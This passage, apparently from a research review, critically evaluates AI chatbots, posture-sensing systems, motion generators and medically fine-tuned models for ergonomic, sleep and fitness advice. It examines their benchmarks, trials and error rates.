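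In AUVA's example of such an error, a safety officer uses a chatbot to write training material on ladders, and the chatbot gives the wrong angle. A worker then sets a ladder at too shallow an angle, falls and is injured. The guide holds the safety officer responsible. Westhoven and Dietz (2025), in *AI-support for processing textual and environmental data in risk assessments*, take a similar position on software that helps with workplace risk assessments, describing AI as a "co-pilot" and leaving the final responsibility with the human expert.

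This advice is sensible for a safety officer, who can look up the right angle, but much less useful to an office worker with a sore wrist, who asks a chatbot because they lack the knowledge to check the answer. The guide partly deals with this by distinguishing between levels of risk. It gives setting up an ergonomic home office as an example of using a chatbot to explore a new topic, though it warns of superficial answers. For high-risk questions, it tells people to consult a specialist. By that standard, it seems reasonable to try a different chair height on a chatbot's advice, since it is easy to change back, but not to rely on a chatbot alone about numb fingers or a new chemical.

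### Little testing of current models

Tests of current frontier models on ergonomic questions are very hard to find. In 2025, AUVA described research on chatbots in workplace safety as still at an early stage, and the few later studies have filled only a small part of this gap.

The closest study to this topic is *Evaluating Generative AI Tools for Personalized Offline Recommendations* (Salinas, Parra and colleagues, 2025), which the researchers believe is the first comparison of its kind. It concerns software developers at risk of repetitive strain injury, which is pain or damage from repeated movements such as typing. Five models (Gemini, Phi-4, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.2) suggest activities away from the screen, using a profile that includes the person's schedule, preferences and the weather. An occupational health professional and the users then judge whether each suggestion is relevant.

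The profiles address the lack of specificity, but a relevant suggestion may not be enough. For example, a walk with a friend may suit the person perfectly but leave their mouse badly placed. Because the design is limited to suggestions for activities away from the screen, it can't show whether a model would suggest changing the workstation or the workload.

Methods from neighbouring fields would suit ergonomics. In *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a test of safety in daily life, a model passes an unsafe case only if it names and explains the risk. Simply refusing to answer counts as a failure, as does refusing a harmless request. For *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025), safety engineers and researchers compared two versions of a specialised system side by side without knowing which was which. But they reviewed only ten questions, and no front-line workers took part.

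Newer general-purpose chatbots probably make fewer of the factual mistakes that the 2023 review found, such as recommending fresh air for sleepiness. It is less certain that they ask for the desk height or mention the employer. In the CARE-Bench test of medical conversations, recent models still rarely asked for missing information. A useful ergonomic test would ask a model the same question with and without measurements, check the numbers in the answers, and record whether they suggested changes that only the employer could make.

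## Ergonomic systems that measure posture and retrieve guidelines

Some researchers have built systems that use video, photographs or a pressure-sensitive seat to measure a person's posture before giving ergonomic advice. In the strongest result for this approach, one system found the right problem and solution in 80% of workplace videos, compared with 56% for the general-purpose model inside it when used alone. The test used only 25 videos, and none of the developers has published evidence that their system reduces pain.

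### From video to advice

Yong and Lee (2026), in *Automated Ergonomic Problem and Solution Identification From Videos*, describe a system for workers and managers who have no ergonomist to ask. It takes a video of someone working and names the main ergonomic problem and a remedy. The system uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which can process video, but leaves the analysis of posture to separate software because models of this kind are imprecise about body positions. It works in six steps:

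1. Software estimates the positions of the worker's joints in three dimensions for every frame of the video.
2. From these positions, the system calculates the joint angles that reveal stooping, squatting, kneeling, raised arms or a bent neck.
3. It checks whether an awkward posture recurs at least four times within a minute or lasts for a whole minute.
4. Gemini identifies the task from the video, along with risks that don't depend on posture, such as a vibrating tool.
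5. The system looks up the task, the posture and the other risks in a database built from official guidelines, which links them to likely symptoms and remedies.
6. Gemini receives the matching entries and writes the answer.

Step 2 calculates the angles with simple geometry. For example, if someone's shoulders are 35 cm in front of their hips and 35 cm above them, their trunk leans forward at 45°.

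For step 3, the system compares the posture at each moment with the posture at every other moment and records the results in a grid called a self-similarity matrix. Suppose someone raises a drill overhead at 5, 20, 35 and 50 seconds. These four moments match one another but not the moments in between, so the system counts the posture as repeated. If the person holds the drill up for the whole minute, all the moments match and the system counts the posture as fixed. The thresholds for repeated and fixed postures come from the Rapid Entire Body Assessment (REBA), a scoring method that ergonomists use to rate the risk of a posture. A single photograph can't show how often someone adopts a posture or how long they hold it.

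The database in step 5 is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items. Yong and Lee built it from public guidelines, including a booklet of simple solutions for construction workers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). To give an invented example, the graph might link drilling into a ceiling to raised arms, raised arms to sore shoulders, and all of these to a drill extension that lets the worker keep their arms lower. CLBP-GPT, the back pain system described earlier, searches for passages that resemble the complaint, whereas this system follows fixed links from the task and posture to the remedy. The fixed links make its advice easier to trace, but if Gemini misidentifies the task in step 4, they can lead to a remedy for a different job.

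### The test on 25 videos

Yong and Lee collected 25 videos from the web, each at least a minute long and each showing one problem covered by the guidelines. The tasks included overhead drilling and bricklaying. Two reviewers independently checked the answers against public guidelines, and when they disagreed the lower score counted. The full system's accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.56 for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

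In one video, a worker finishing drywall spends much of the time with raised arms, pushing against the surface. The full system identified this as the problem, while Gemini alone named back bending and suggested a remedy that would have left the shoulders under the same strain and might have caused knee pain. A worker who followed that advice could easily think the problem was solved.

If each video counts as simply right or wrong, the scores are 20 and 14 out of 25. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.61 to 0.91 for the full system and 0.37 to 0.73 for Gemini alone. They overlap, but that doesn't settle the question, because both systems worked on the same videos. The better comparison uses only the videos on which one system was right and the other was wrong. Several different splits would produce the same totals:

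| Only the full system right | Only Gemini right | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the two were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 6 videos | 0 videos | 3% |
| 7 videos | 1 video | 7% |
| 8 videos | 2 videos | 11% |
| 11 videos | 5 videos | 21% |

In the top row, the full system gets every video right that Gemini did, plus six more, which would be fairly good evidence of an improvement. In the bottom row, it corrects eleven of Gemini's mistakes but gets five videos wrong that Gemini got right, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Yong and Lee report only the totals, so readers can't tell which row applies.

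The reviewers agreed on 93% of their verdicts. If they gave 75 verdicts (25 on each system's answers and 25 on the retrieved knowledge), they disagreed on about five, and kappa was roughly 0.8, which is good agreement. But every dispute was settled in favour of the lower verdict, and the two systems differ by only six videos. If most of the disputes concerned Gemini's answers, choosing the higher verdict instead would have almost closed the gap.

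A more serious problem is that the reviewers judged the answers by the same kind of guidelines that the system retrieves. They could have marked Gemini wrong for suggesting a sensible remedy that the guidelines don't mention. Yong and Lee compare their 0.80 favourably with a 1999 study in which ergonomics experts agreed on only about 65% of problems and solutions, but that disagreement also suggests that many workplaces have more than one defensible answer. A test with one guideline problem per video therefore partly measures how closely an answer follows the guidelines. This is still useful, since following official guidance is a reasonable aim, but an answer can follow the guidelines without giving the best remedy.

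The gain may also owe less to the retrieved guidelines than the researchers suggest, because the full system had the posture analysis too, and Gemini alone had neither. In the drywall example, telling Gemini that the worker's arms stayed up for most of the video might have been enough. Retrieval by itself often did little in the medical tests described earlier, so the posture measurements may explain much of the gain. As with CLBP-GPT, only a test of each addition by itself could separate the two effects.

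Every video contained a problem, so the test can't measure how often the system would flag someone who was working safely. This matters particularly for office work, because almost anyone who uses a laptop bends their neck for more than a minute. The system would probably flag nearly all of them, including the many who have no pain.

### ErgoChat and photographs of workers

Fan, Mei and colleagues (2024) built *ErgoChat* from an openly available design that combines an image encoder with Llama 2, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on general pictures and captions, then fine-tuned it on 1,700 photographs of construction work. The text with each photograph described what the worker was doing and whether the posture was risky, defined as a REBA rating of medium or higher. For example, one photograph shows someone working on a fence with their head pushed forward, which the text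 describes as an ergonomic risk.

The researchers tested ErgoChat on 200 other photographs. When they asked whether the worker was exposed to postural risks, ErgoChat was right 96.5% of the time and the same model without the fine-tuning 95%, a difference of three photographs. Fan and colleagues don't report how many of the photographs showed a worker at risk. If nearly all did, a program that always answered "yes" would have done about as well.

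Fine-tuning made a much clearer difference to the written descriptions. Fifty people compared descriptions from the two versions without being told which was which, and chose ErgoChat's as more accurate in 84.4% of cases. The researchers call these people experts, but only 10% rated themselves as experts in ergonomics, and 46% as novices or as having only basic awareness. On a scale from 0% to 100%, they rated the description they chose as 69.7% more accurate on average. The researchers treat this as a gain in accuracy, but it only measures how strongly people preferred one description.

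ErgoChat's descriptions also contained 40% of the words in the expert's descriptions, up from 15% before fine-tuning. Some of that increase must come from learning how the expert writes rather than from identifying posture more accurately. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that ErgoChat sometimes misdescribes what a worker is doing and then misses the risk.

The test compared ErgoChat only with the model it was fine-tuned from, so it doesn't show whether a current frontier model would do better without fine-tuning. The test also covered only descriptions of the risk, not advice on what to change.

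### SitLLM and seat pressure

*SitLLM* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the situation of someone at a desk, because it uses pressure sensors in a seat. It fine-tunes a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to interpret a map of the pressure across the seat and backrest. The software divides the map into patches and converts each patch into numbers of the kind the model uses to represent words. The model also receives the sensor layout, summary figures such as the highest and average pressure, and the person's question.

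Eight volunteers sat in about 120 postures while three experts described the postures. GPT-4o then wrote most of the training material. For each example, it received an expert's description and five related passages from medical datasets, and wrote three possible answers. The best answer was selected using an automatic score. This produced 9,255 training examples from 1,063 pressure recordings.

The test used 1,000 further examples from two people who had not taken part in the training. Experts scored the answers from 0 to 1:

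| Task | SitLLM | Same model before fine-tuning | GPT-4o | Best score by any general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the posture | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Suggesting corrections | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 (GPT-4o) |
| Describing the posture | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Answering health questions | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The clearest finding is that fine-tuning raised a tiny model to roughly the level of models many times its size. A model this small could run on an office device without sending data about the person's body to a company's servers. SitLLM's lead over the best general models is much smaller, and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than SitLLM at describing the posture.

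The comparison's design also favours SitLLM. The general models received the pressure readings as a long string of numbers, while SitLLM had a component designed to interpret them. The reference answers for the test came from the same process as the training examples, so SitLLM had been trained to write the expected kind of answer. The scoring criteria rewarded coverage and specialist terms but didn't include safety as a separate item. The 1,000 test questions covered only two people, which is weak evidence of how the system would handle other bodies and chairs.

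Gao and colleagues also trained a version without any examples of health questions, to test whether it could still answer them. They report the same scores for this version as for the fully trained one, 0.834 from experts and 0.798 from GPT-4o acting as a grader. The two versions' answers can't have been identical, because they differ on measures of overlap with the reference answers. Either the matching scores are a coincidence or the paper repeats one version's scores for the other.

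The paper prints two answers to someone who feels a lot of pressure at the front of their thighs when sitting and worries about varicose veins and numb legs. GPT-4o recommends adjusting the sitting posture, using "a more ergonomic chair" and moving every hour. SitLLM's answer is easier to act on. It says that too much weight is on the front edge of the seat, and recommends sitting right back in the chair, setting the height and tilt so that hips and knees are at about 90 degrees, and getting up every 30 minutes.

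But more specific advice can still be wrong for the person. Pressure under the thighs often means the seat is too high for the person's legs. In that case, sitting further back may make the pressure worse, and the remedy is to lower the chair or add a footrest. SitLLM's advice mentions the chair's height but not whether to raise or lower it. Seat sensors can't show whether the person's feet reach the floor, so asking about this would have helped more than the pressure map.

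Both answers also treat varicose veins as a possible result of sitting this way. Gao and colleagues designed SitLLM around diseases that bad sitting might cause, and they call poor posture a critical factor in long-term musculoskeletal disorders. The back pain research described earlier supports that claim only weakly. A sensor can make the description of a posture more accurate, but it can't correct mistaken beliefs about its effects on the body.

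### Errors in measuring posture

Commercial products that assess posture from video can be inaccurate. A Virginia Tech study, *Evaluating the accuracy and feasibility of a commercial AI-powered ergonomic assessment system* (2026), compared one such product with 3D motion capture, the standard for accuracy, in ten participants. The product made substantial errors in joint angles, especially for the left elbow and both wrists, and in its risk estimates. Its results also varied considerably between three camera positions.

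Wrist angles are difficult to measure because an error in locating a joint changes the angle more when the body segment is short. As a rough calculation, if the software places a joint 2 cm from its true position, the measured angle of the trunk changes by about 2°, since the hips and shoulders are about 50 cm apart. The same error changes the angle of the hand by about 13°, since the wrist and knuckles are only about 9 cm apart. REBA gives a worse score to a wrist bent by more than 15°, so an error of this size can make the software flag a safe wrist posture or miss a risky one.

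The researchers also interviewed ten ergonomics professionals who had used the product on car assembly work. The professionals found it easy to use and liked its visual display, but had doubts about its reliability in cluttered workplaces and for tasks with fine hand movements. An easy, attractive display could make errors more harmful, because people without training have little reason to question a coloured figure with an angle printed beside each joint.

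These findings apply only partly to the Michigan system. It detects large movements, such as stooping and raising the arms, for which small errors matter less, and it only has to detect that a posture recurs or lasts. But Yong and Lee took their videos from the web, where the camera could be anywhere, and they didn't check the estimated joint positions against motion capture. The wrists, which may matter most for someone who types all day, are likely to be the joints a camera measures least accurately.

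### Animated demonstrations

Newer models can generate an animation of a moving figure from a written description. *Evaluating Generative Text-to-Motion for Occupational Wellbeing Recommender Systems* (Dibenedetto, Labianca and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such animations could teach people to move safely at work. The researchers had already built SAFELIFT, which analyses a video of someone lifting and shows a corrected posture as a stick figure. They hoped generated animations would look more natural.

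Small distances matter in lifting. NIOSH publishes an equation for the heaviest load that a person should lift in a given situation:

recommended limit = 23 kg × (25 ÷ H) × five other factors

Here H is the horizontal distance in centimetres from the ankles to the hands, with a minimum of 25, and each of the other factors is at most 1. If those factors all equal 1, the limit is 23 kg at 25 cm and 11.5 kg at 50 cm, so a 12 kg box is well within the limit at 25 cm but slightly over it at 50 cm. An animation that shows the box 25 cm too far from the body would teach people to lift it unsafely.

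Three models generated animations of a person reaching 10, 30 or 60 cm above their head, and the researchers measured the height of the wrists:

| Model | Asked for 10 cm | Asked for 30 cm | Asked for 60 cm | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionGPT-3 | 42 cm | 22 cm | 26 cm | 24 cm |
| FineMoGen | 49 cm | 64 cm | 70 cm | 28 cm |
| MoMask | 40 cm | 85 cm | 128 cm | 51 cm |

None of the nine results was within 5 cm of the target. When the researchers described the distance as a hand's width, a forearm or half an arm, two of the nine results were within 5 cm. This was probably luck, since the same models missed the other targets.

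Dibenedetto and colleagues conclude that the models fail strict safety limits such as the NIOSH equation. Their measurements don't fully support this, because they measured overhead reaching, not lifting, and chose the 5 cm tolerance themselves. But errors of 20 to 50 cm would exceed any reasonable tolerance, and a model that doesn't account for a distance above the head probably won't account for one in front of the body either.

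Further training didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained one version of MoMask on recordings of 17 people lifting loads and another on those recordings plus its original data. Both versions produced much less realistic general movements, and neither produced clearly better lifting movements. The researchers blame noisy single-camera recordings and short, repetitive descriptions. Fine-tuning improved SitLLM a great deal, so the quality of the examples may matter more here than the method.

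Ordinary viewers may choose to follow inaccurate animations. Thirty-three people with no experience of the task watched animations of one correct movement from the three models and from SAFELIFT. Twenty-three thought MotionGPT-3 looked most natural, and only one chose SAFELIFT. Fifteen thought SAFELIFT seemed most accurate, and 10 chose MotionGPT-3. But 15 said they would follow MotionGPT-3 at work, compared with 9 for SAFELIFT, even though MotionGPT-3 missed its targets by 24 cm on average.

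### Trials that measure pain

All of these tests assess a system's output, so they don't show whether its users have less pain. Trials that measure this are rare. The systematic review *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence* (Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues, 2025) screened 1,255 articles published from 2018 onwards. Only two tested an AI tool in a workplace and measured its effect on injury or illness. The review rated one as medium quality and the other as low. It excluded about 36 others that concerned a workplace AI tool but didn't measure its effect on workers' health.

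The medium-quality study, *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Health Program on Workers* (Anan, Kajiki and colleagues, 2021), is a Japanese trial that randomly assigned electronics company employees who had neck, shoulder or back complaints to two groups. For 12 weeks, a chatbot sent 48 of them a daily exercise that took no more than a minute, such as a stretch, a posture exercise or a short mindfulness practice. The other 46 continued with the company's usual three-minute exercise break. The share with severe symptoms fell from 77% to 33% in the chatbot group and from 76% to 67% in the other group.

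This effect is probably too large to be due to chance, but it may be exaggerated. Everyone knew which group they were in and rated their own pain, so people who had received a new program may have been inclined to report an improvement. In the chatbot group, 75% said their symptoms had improved, compared with 7% in the other group. The chatbot was also simple. Users picked their replies from a list, and it didn't measure posture or write its own advice. It may have helped mostly because people kept up the program, which 92% of the group did for the full 12 weeks.

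A trial at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany tests an assistant that measures posture. Schmid, Diener and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of a personalized AI-based health assistant to reduce musculoskeletal complaints*, recruited 99 full-time office workers with musculoskeletal complaints. One group uses the assistant during working hours for 12 weeks, and the other receives nothing. The assistant assesses how people sit, recommends exercises and reminds them to change position or take a break. It appears to be the one from the institute's *SMIGAA* project, which uses a depth sensor to recognise and correct the person's posture in real time.

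The participants rate their current, average and worst complaints from 0 to 10 at the start, four times during the 12 weeks and six weeks after the end. The last rating can show whether any benefit lasts once the reminders stop. Schmid and colleagues planned to present the results at a conference in Tübingen in September 2025, but they don't appear to have published them by early December 2026. Trials often take more than a year to appear in print, so the delay doesn't mean that the assistant failed.

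If people's ratings typically vary by about 2 points, a trial with two groups of about 50 would reliably detect a moderate benefit of roughly 1.1 points, but could easily miss a smaller one. A positive result would not show whether measuring posture helps, because the Karlsruhe assistant's exercises and reminders might account for any improvement. The Japanese chatbot seems to have reduced pain with daily exercises and no sensor. Testing what the sensor adds would require a third group that gets the same exercises and reminders without it.

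## Models trained further on medical and fitness data

Fine-tuning raised SitLLM, the small model for seat-pressure data, to about the level of models many times its size. Larger models fine-tuned on medical and fitness material usually do better than the general models they started from, but worse than the best general models.

### Medical models and their base models

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, compared six medical models with their base models, the general models they were trained from. Medmarks is a set of 30 public medical tests. In 19, a program can check the answers, which are mostly multiple-choice exam answers or the results of medical calculations. In the other 11, including HealthBench, models write free-text answers, which other models grade.

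The team summarises the results as a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, counting a tie as half a win. The table gives the win rates on the 19 checkable tests and how many times as much computing time each medical model needed as its base model. In the names, "4B" means four billion weights.

| Medical model | Base model | Base win rate | Medical win rate | Computing time |
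|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | 8.8 times |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.376 | 5.9 times |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | 6.5 times |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 | 4.0 times |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 | 8.2 times |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B | 0.603 | 0.598 | 0.6 times |

Five of the six medical models beat their base models. Medical training helped about as much as moving up to the next size of open model (one whose weights anyone can download). Open models with 20 to 40 billion weights had an average win rate of about 0.51, and larger ones about 0.56. The gains from medical training look small partly because win rates cover a narrow range, and the highest, Gemini 3 Pro's, was only 0.663.

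Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than medical knowledge. The five models that improved took four to nine times as long as their base models, probably because they write out more reasoning before they answer. Warner and colleagues point out that Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its base is not. Longer reasoning raises scores even without medical training. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b, for example, had a win rate of 0.552 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.587 at its highest. Baichuan-M3 fits this pattern. Its base already reasons at length, and the medical version took less time and gained nothing. The times are only a rough guide because the team did not optimise every model for speed.

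Training on similar questions may explain another part, since eight of the 30 tests come with published training questions that the developers of a medical model could have used.

Medical training seems to have helped more with written answers than with the checkable tests. On the 11 open-ended tests, Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 0.568, compared with 0.516 for its base model. Baichuan-M2 also beat Qwen3 30B, a newer general model, by 0.476 to 0.413, although Qwen3 30B had been slightly ahead on the checkable tests. This evidence comes from only two medical models, and AI models graded the answers.

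Further training can also damage abilities that the base model had. When Warner and colleagues offered the models a calculator for the medical calculations, Baichuan-M3 got 77 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without one. In 96% of these, it never used the calculator. The team concludes that the model seems to have lost the ability to use such tools during its medical training.

Medmarks gives little information about safety, as its team acknowledges. A medical model with a higher win rate answers more questions correctly, but it may be no less likely to miss a warning sign.

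### Medical models and the best general models

A fine-tuned model can overtake the best general model only if training raises its score by more than its base model's gap to that general model. On the checkable tests, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.202 below Gemini 3 Pro. MedGemma 27B, the version with medical training, scored 0.041 higher than Gemma 3 27B, closing about a fifth of the gap.

*LiveMedBench* (February 2026) compares medical and general models on questions from real patients and clinicians. The researchers collected 2,756 cases in English and Chinese from four online medical communities where verified doctors reply. A small model turned each doctor's reply into about six criteria, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers of 38 models against them. These are some of the scores:

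| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General, proprietary | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | General, proprietary | 28.3% |
| Baichuan-M3 | Medical | 25.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General, open | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General, proprietary | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | General, open | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General, proprietary | 6.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 5.9% |

The researchers' conclusion that general models consistently outperform medical ones holds only for the very best general models. Baichuan-M3, a medical model, beat Gemini 3 Pro and most of the open general models.

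Much of the ranking is due to differences in model size. Baichuan-M3 has almost nine times as many weights as MedGemma 27B and scored more than four times as high. The largest proprietary models probably have even more weights, though their developers don't publish the numbers.

The age of the base model matters too. Baichuan-M2 clearly improved on Qwen 2.5, but the next generation of Qwen, with no special medical training, did slightly better on the checkable tests. In this case, medical training improved results about as much as one generation of general progress did.

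Size and age don't fully explain the scores. Qwen3-14B scored far higher than MedGemma 27B, though it has about half as many weights and came out at about the same time. One possible reason is that 43% of the cases are in Chinese, which may favour models from Chinese companies, such as Qwen and Baichuan.

The exact ranking is also uncertain because an OpenAI model graded the answers and OpenAI's models came first. In a check on 50 cases, the grader's scores correlated moderately (0.54) with two physicians' scores. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the Medmarks tests with checkable answers but scored less than half as much as GPT-5.2 here, so rankings depend heavily on the kind of test.

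Unlike Medmarks, LiveMedBench measures safety separately. About 7% of its criteria concern safety, for example whether the answer avoids a treatment that would be dangerous for this patient. The error rates were:

| Criteria | GPT-5.2 | GPT-OSS 120B | Baichuan-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.5% | 45.5% | 44.0% |
| Completeness | 49.6% | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 38.2% | 45.0% | 48.4% |

Baichuan-M3, the medical model, and GPT-OSS 120B had almost the same overall score. Baichuan-M3 was slightly more accurate but left out considerably more information. It also did slightly worse on safety, though that difference could be due to chance. This comparison is weak evidence about medical models in general, but it doesn't support the idea that medical training makes a model's advice safer.

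### Failure to ask for missing information

Even the highest-scoring models in LiveMedBench often gave advice without asking for information they needed, as models also did in CARE-Bench. LiveMedBench probably understates the problem because the researchers' software discarded posts that contained half or less of the facts needed to answer the question, so the remaining questions are unusually complete. Only about 124 cases (4.5%) are mainly about seeking context.

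More medical knowledge may not help much with this. The researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the errors in the 100 worst answers from each of several leading models. Between 35% and 48% of the errors came from neglecting details about the patient, and 22% to 32% from applying a guideline too broadly. Gaps in knowledge and invented facts each accounted for no more than about 8%. No physician checked this classification, so the percentages are approximate.

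In a retrieval test on new cases from January 2026, access to medical sources raised GPT-5.2's score only from 36.8% to 37.2%, but raised Qwen3-14B's from 8.7% to 15.5%. Smaller models seem to lack knowledge that the largest ones already have, so further medical training probably helps smaller models more as well.

A model fine-tuned only on questions paired with finished answers learns to answer at once. Fine-tuning could still help if many of the examples begin with a question back to the patient, because the model can then learn to ask. Google trained a version of Gemini in this way for the trial by Sayres and colleagues, and users preferred it.

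### Google's model for sleep and fitness

Advice on sleep and exercise, like ergonomic advice, concerns daily habits and often depends on measurements. *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2024) describes PH-LLM, a version of Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 fine-tuned to interpret data from Fitbit and Pixel watches. Nature Medicine later published the work as *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

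The team prepared 857 case studies from real users' data, 507 on sleep and 350 on fitness. A sleep case contains the person's age, gender and up to 29 days of sleep records, and the answer describes what stands out, suggests causes and recommends changes. A fitness case contains 30 days of training, sleep and heart data, and the answer rates how ready the person is for a workout that day.

The researchers set aside 50 cases of each kind for the final test. For the other 757, Gemini drafted the answers, and specialists in sleep medicine and athletic training corrected them. Splitting the answers into sections produced 2,871 examples, and the team trained the model on about 70% of them. This is a small training set by the usual standards of medical models.

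For the final test, the specialists wrote answers from scratch. A different specialist then rated three answers to each case, from PH-LLM, the original Gemini and the human expert, scoring each from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. The team also gave both models multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and five experts in each field answered them for comparison.

| | Gemini Ultra 1.0 | PH-LLM | Human experts |
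|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep cases, average rating | 4.51 | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Sleep medicine exam | 77% | 79% | 76% |
| Fitness exam | 88% | 88% | 71% |

On the sleep cases, fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap between Gemini and the experts. On the fitness cases, neither model's overall rating differed significantly from the experts', so there was little left to gain. PH-LLM scored higher than the experts on both exams, as the Nature Medicine abstract highlights, but so did the original Gemini. Fine-tuning added two points in sleep medicine and nothing in fitness.

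Fine-tuning improved the sections on what stood out in the sleep data and on its likely causes, but made no clear difference to the recommendations, which are the part a user can act on. The specialists found the recommendations hardest to write because the data didn't include the person's job or family situation. For example, advice to keep a regular bedtime is unrealistic for a shift worker.

In one published answer, PH-LLM justified its advice with a work schedule that was not in the data. The data came from a man in his early twenties who went to bed at times ranging from 4:10 pm to after 6 am. PH-LLM stated that it had too little information about outside causes, but then recommended sleeping from 11:30 pm to 7:15 am to suit his "current work schedule". His bedtimes could easily be those of someone who works nights. The prompt also included an instruction to ask him one question to understand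 his sleep better. The model's question was whether he knew how long it takes to "lose or gain a day" after shifting his sleep, which would have revealed nothing about his job.

The specialists rated potential harm in a separate question. On the sleep cases, fine-tuning significantly improved the ratings on four questions about relevant knowledge, use of the person's data and interpretation, but did not significantly improve the harm rating. On the fitness cases, PH-LLM and the experts did not differ significantly on any question. With only 50 cases in each field, the test could easily miss a rare but harmful error.

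In interviews, the specialists described the models as cautious but said they sometimes failed to recognise that a person was sleeping too little or missed signs of declining fitness, and that either mistake could hurt someone. PH-LLM's ratings may also be too high, because the specialists who rated its answers had edited the examples it learned from. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes it harder to tell good answers from very good ones.

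### Added tools in place of further training

The next large study by Google's researchers, *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, Nature, October 2026), built a system around Gemini 2 instead of training a new model. One part of the system writes and runs code to analyse the person's data, another looks up medical sources, and a third acts as a coach. A coordinating program selects which parts to use and combines their answers.

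The part that looks up sources scored 83.6% on more than 2,000 exam questions, compared with 81.8% for plain Gemini. This gain is about as small as PH-LLM's in sleep medicine. The tools helped much more with personal data. The system's code for analysing this data passed 75.5% of tests at the first attempt, compared with 58.4% for plain Gemini. Five clinicians rated 65% of the system's health summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% of plain Gemini's.

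These figures don't show that tools work better than fine-tuning, because the study didn't include PH-LLM and used a newer base model. But tools have the practical advantage that the developer can replace the base model without repeating any training. The data analysis and the search for sources also improved results with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The drawback is that the complete system took an average of 205 seconds to reply, compared with 36 seconds for a simpler single-agent system.

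Heydari and colleagues measured safety separately from usefulness. Experts judged that 83% of the health summaries had no or minimal potential for harm, 15% could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm. Clinicians rated 96% of the same kind of summary as comprehensive, so a thorough summary can still contain something harmful. The summaries covered only 30 people, so the 2% must come from very few judgements. The article's main text gives no matching figures for plain Gemini, so it is unclear whether the tools made the summaries safer.

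Google is also developing a health coach for the public. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes an advisory panel of health experts, input from fitness coaches and feedback from thousands of users. These steps are sensible, but user feedback is unlikely to reveal dangerous omissions.

### Further training for fitness advice

Other researchers have continued to fine-tune models for fitness. Zhao, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training*, a paper from July 2026, describe FitOne, which they made from two sizes of Qwen3. They trained it in three stages:

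1. The model learned to predict the next word in fitness guidelines, research papers and textbooks, mixed with general text so that it wouldn't lose other abilities. This material contained 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words).
2. It learned from worked examples, each with a question, step-by-step reasoning and an answer. Other models wrote these from the fitness texts and checked them.
3. It wrote 16 answers to each of many questions, and the training made the better answers more probable.

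The third stage is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software gives each answer a reward and compares it with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to an exam question are right and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, so it becomes more probable. Each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.6 and becomes less probable. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the method skips the question.

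The software also rewarded exercise plans that stated how often, how hard and how long to exercise, what kind of exercise to do, the total amount and how to progress. ChatGPT 3.5 mostly left out these details in the study by Zaleski and colleagues. The reward depended only on whether the plan had these parts, so a plan with the wrong frequency could still earn it. A separate model, trained on experts' preferences, judged the content.

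The researchers tested FitOne on questions from two professional exams, one for exercise physiologists (ACSM-EP) and one for strength coaches (NSCA-CSCS). The smaller version, with eight billion weights, had these scores:

| | Qwen3-8B | FitOne-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise physiologists' exam | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| – section on exercise prescription | 45.9 | 56.4 |
| – section on risk management and professional duties | 55.4 | 56.8 |
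| Strength coaches' exam | 69.6 | 78.5 |

The overall gains that Zhao and colleagues report, 10.09% and 12.73%, are relative to the base model's scores and amount to 5.2 and 8.9 exam points. FitOne's average on general tests also rose, from 67.9 to 70.8, so the fitness training doesn't seem to have damaged its other abilities the way Baichuan-M3's training did.

The researchers also report that FitOne outperforms leading proprietary models on these exams, which would make it an exception to the pattern in LiveMedBench. A specialised model is most likely to outperform a general one on a narrow exam. FitOne was also trained on the official guidelines of the American College of Sports Medicine, the organisation behind the first exam, and these cover much of that exam's content. A general model that can look up the same guidelines might do as well.

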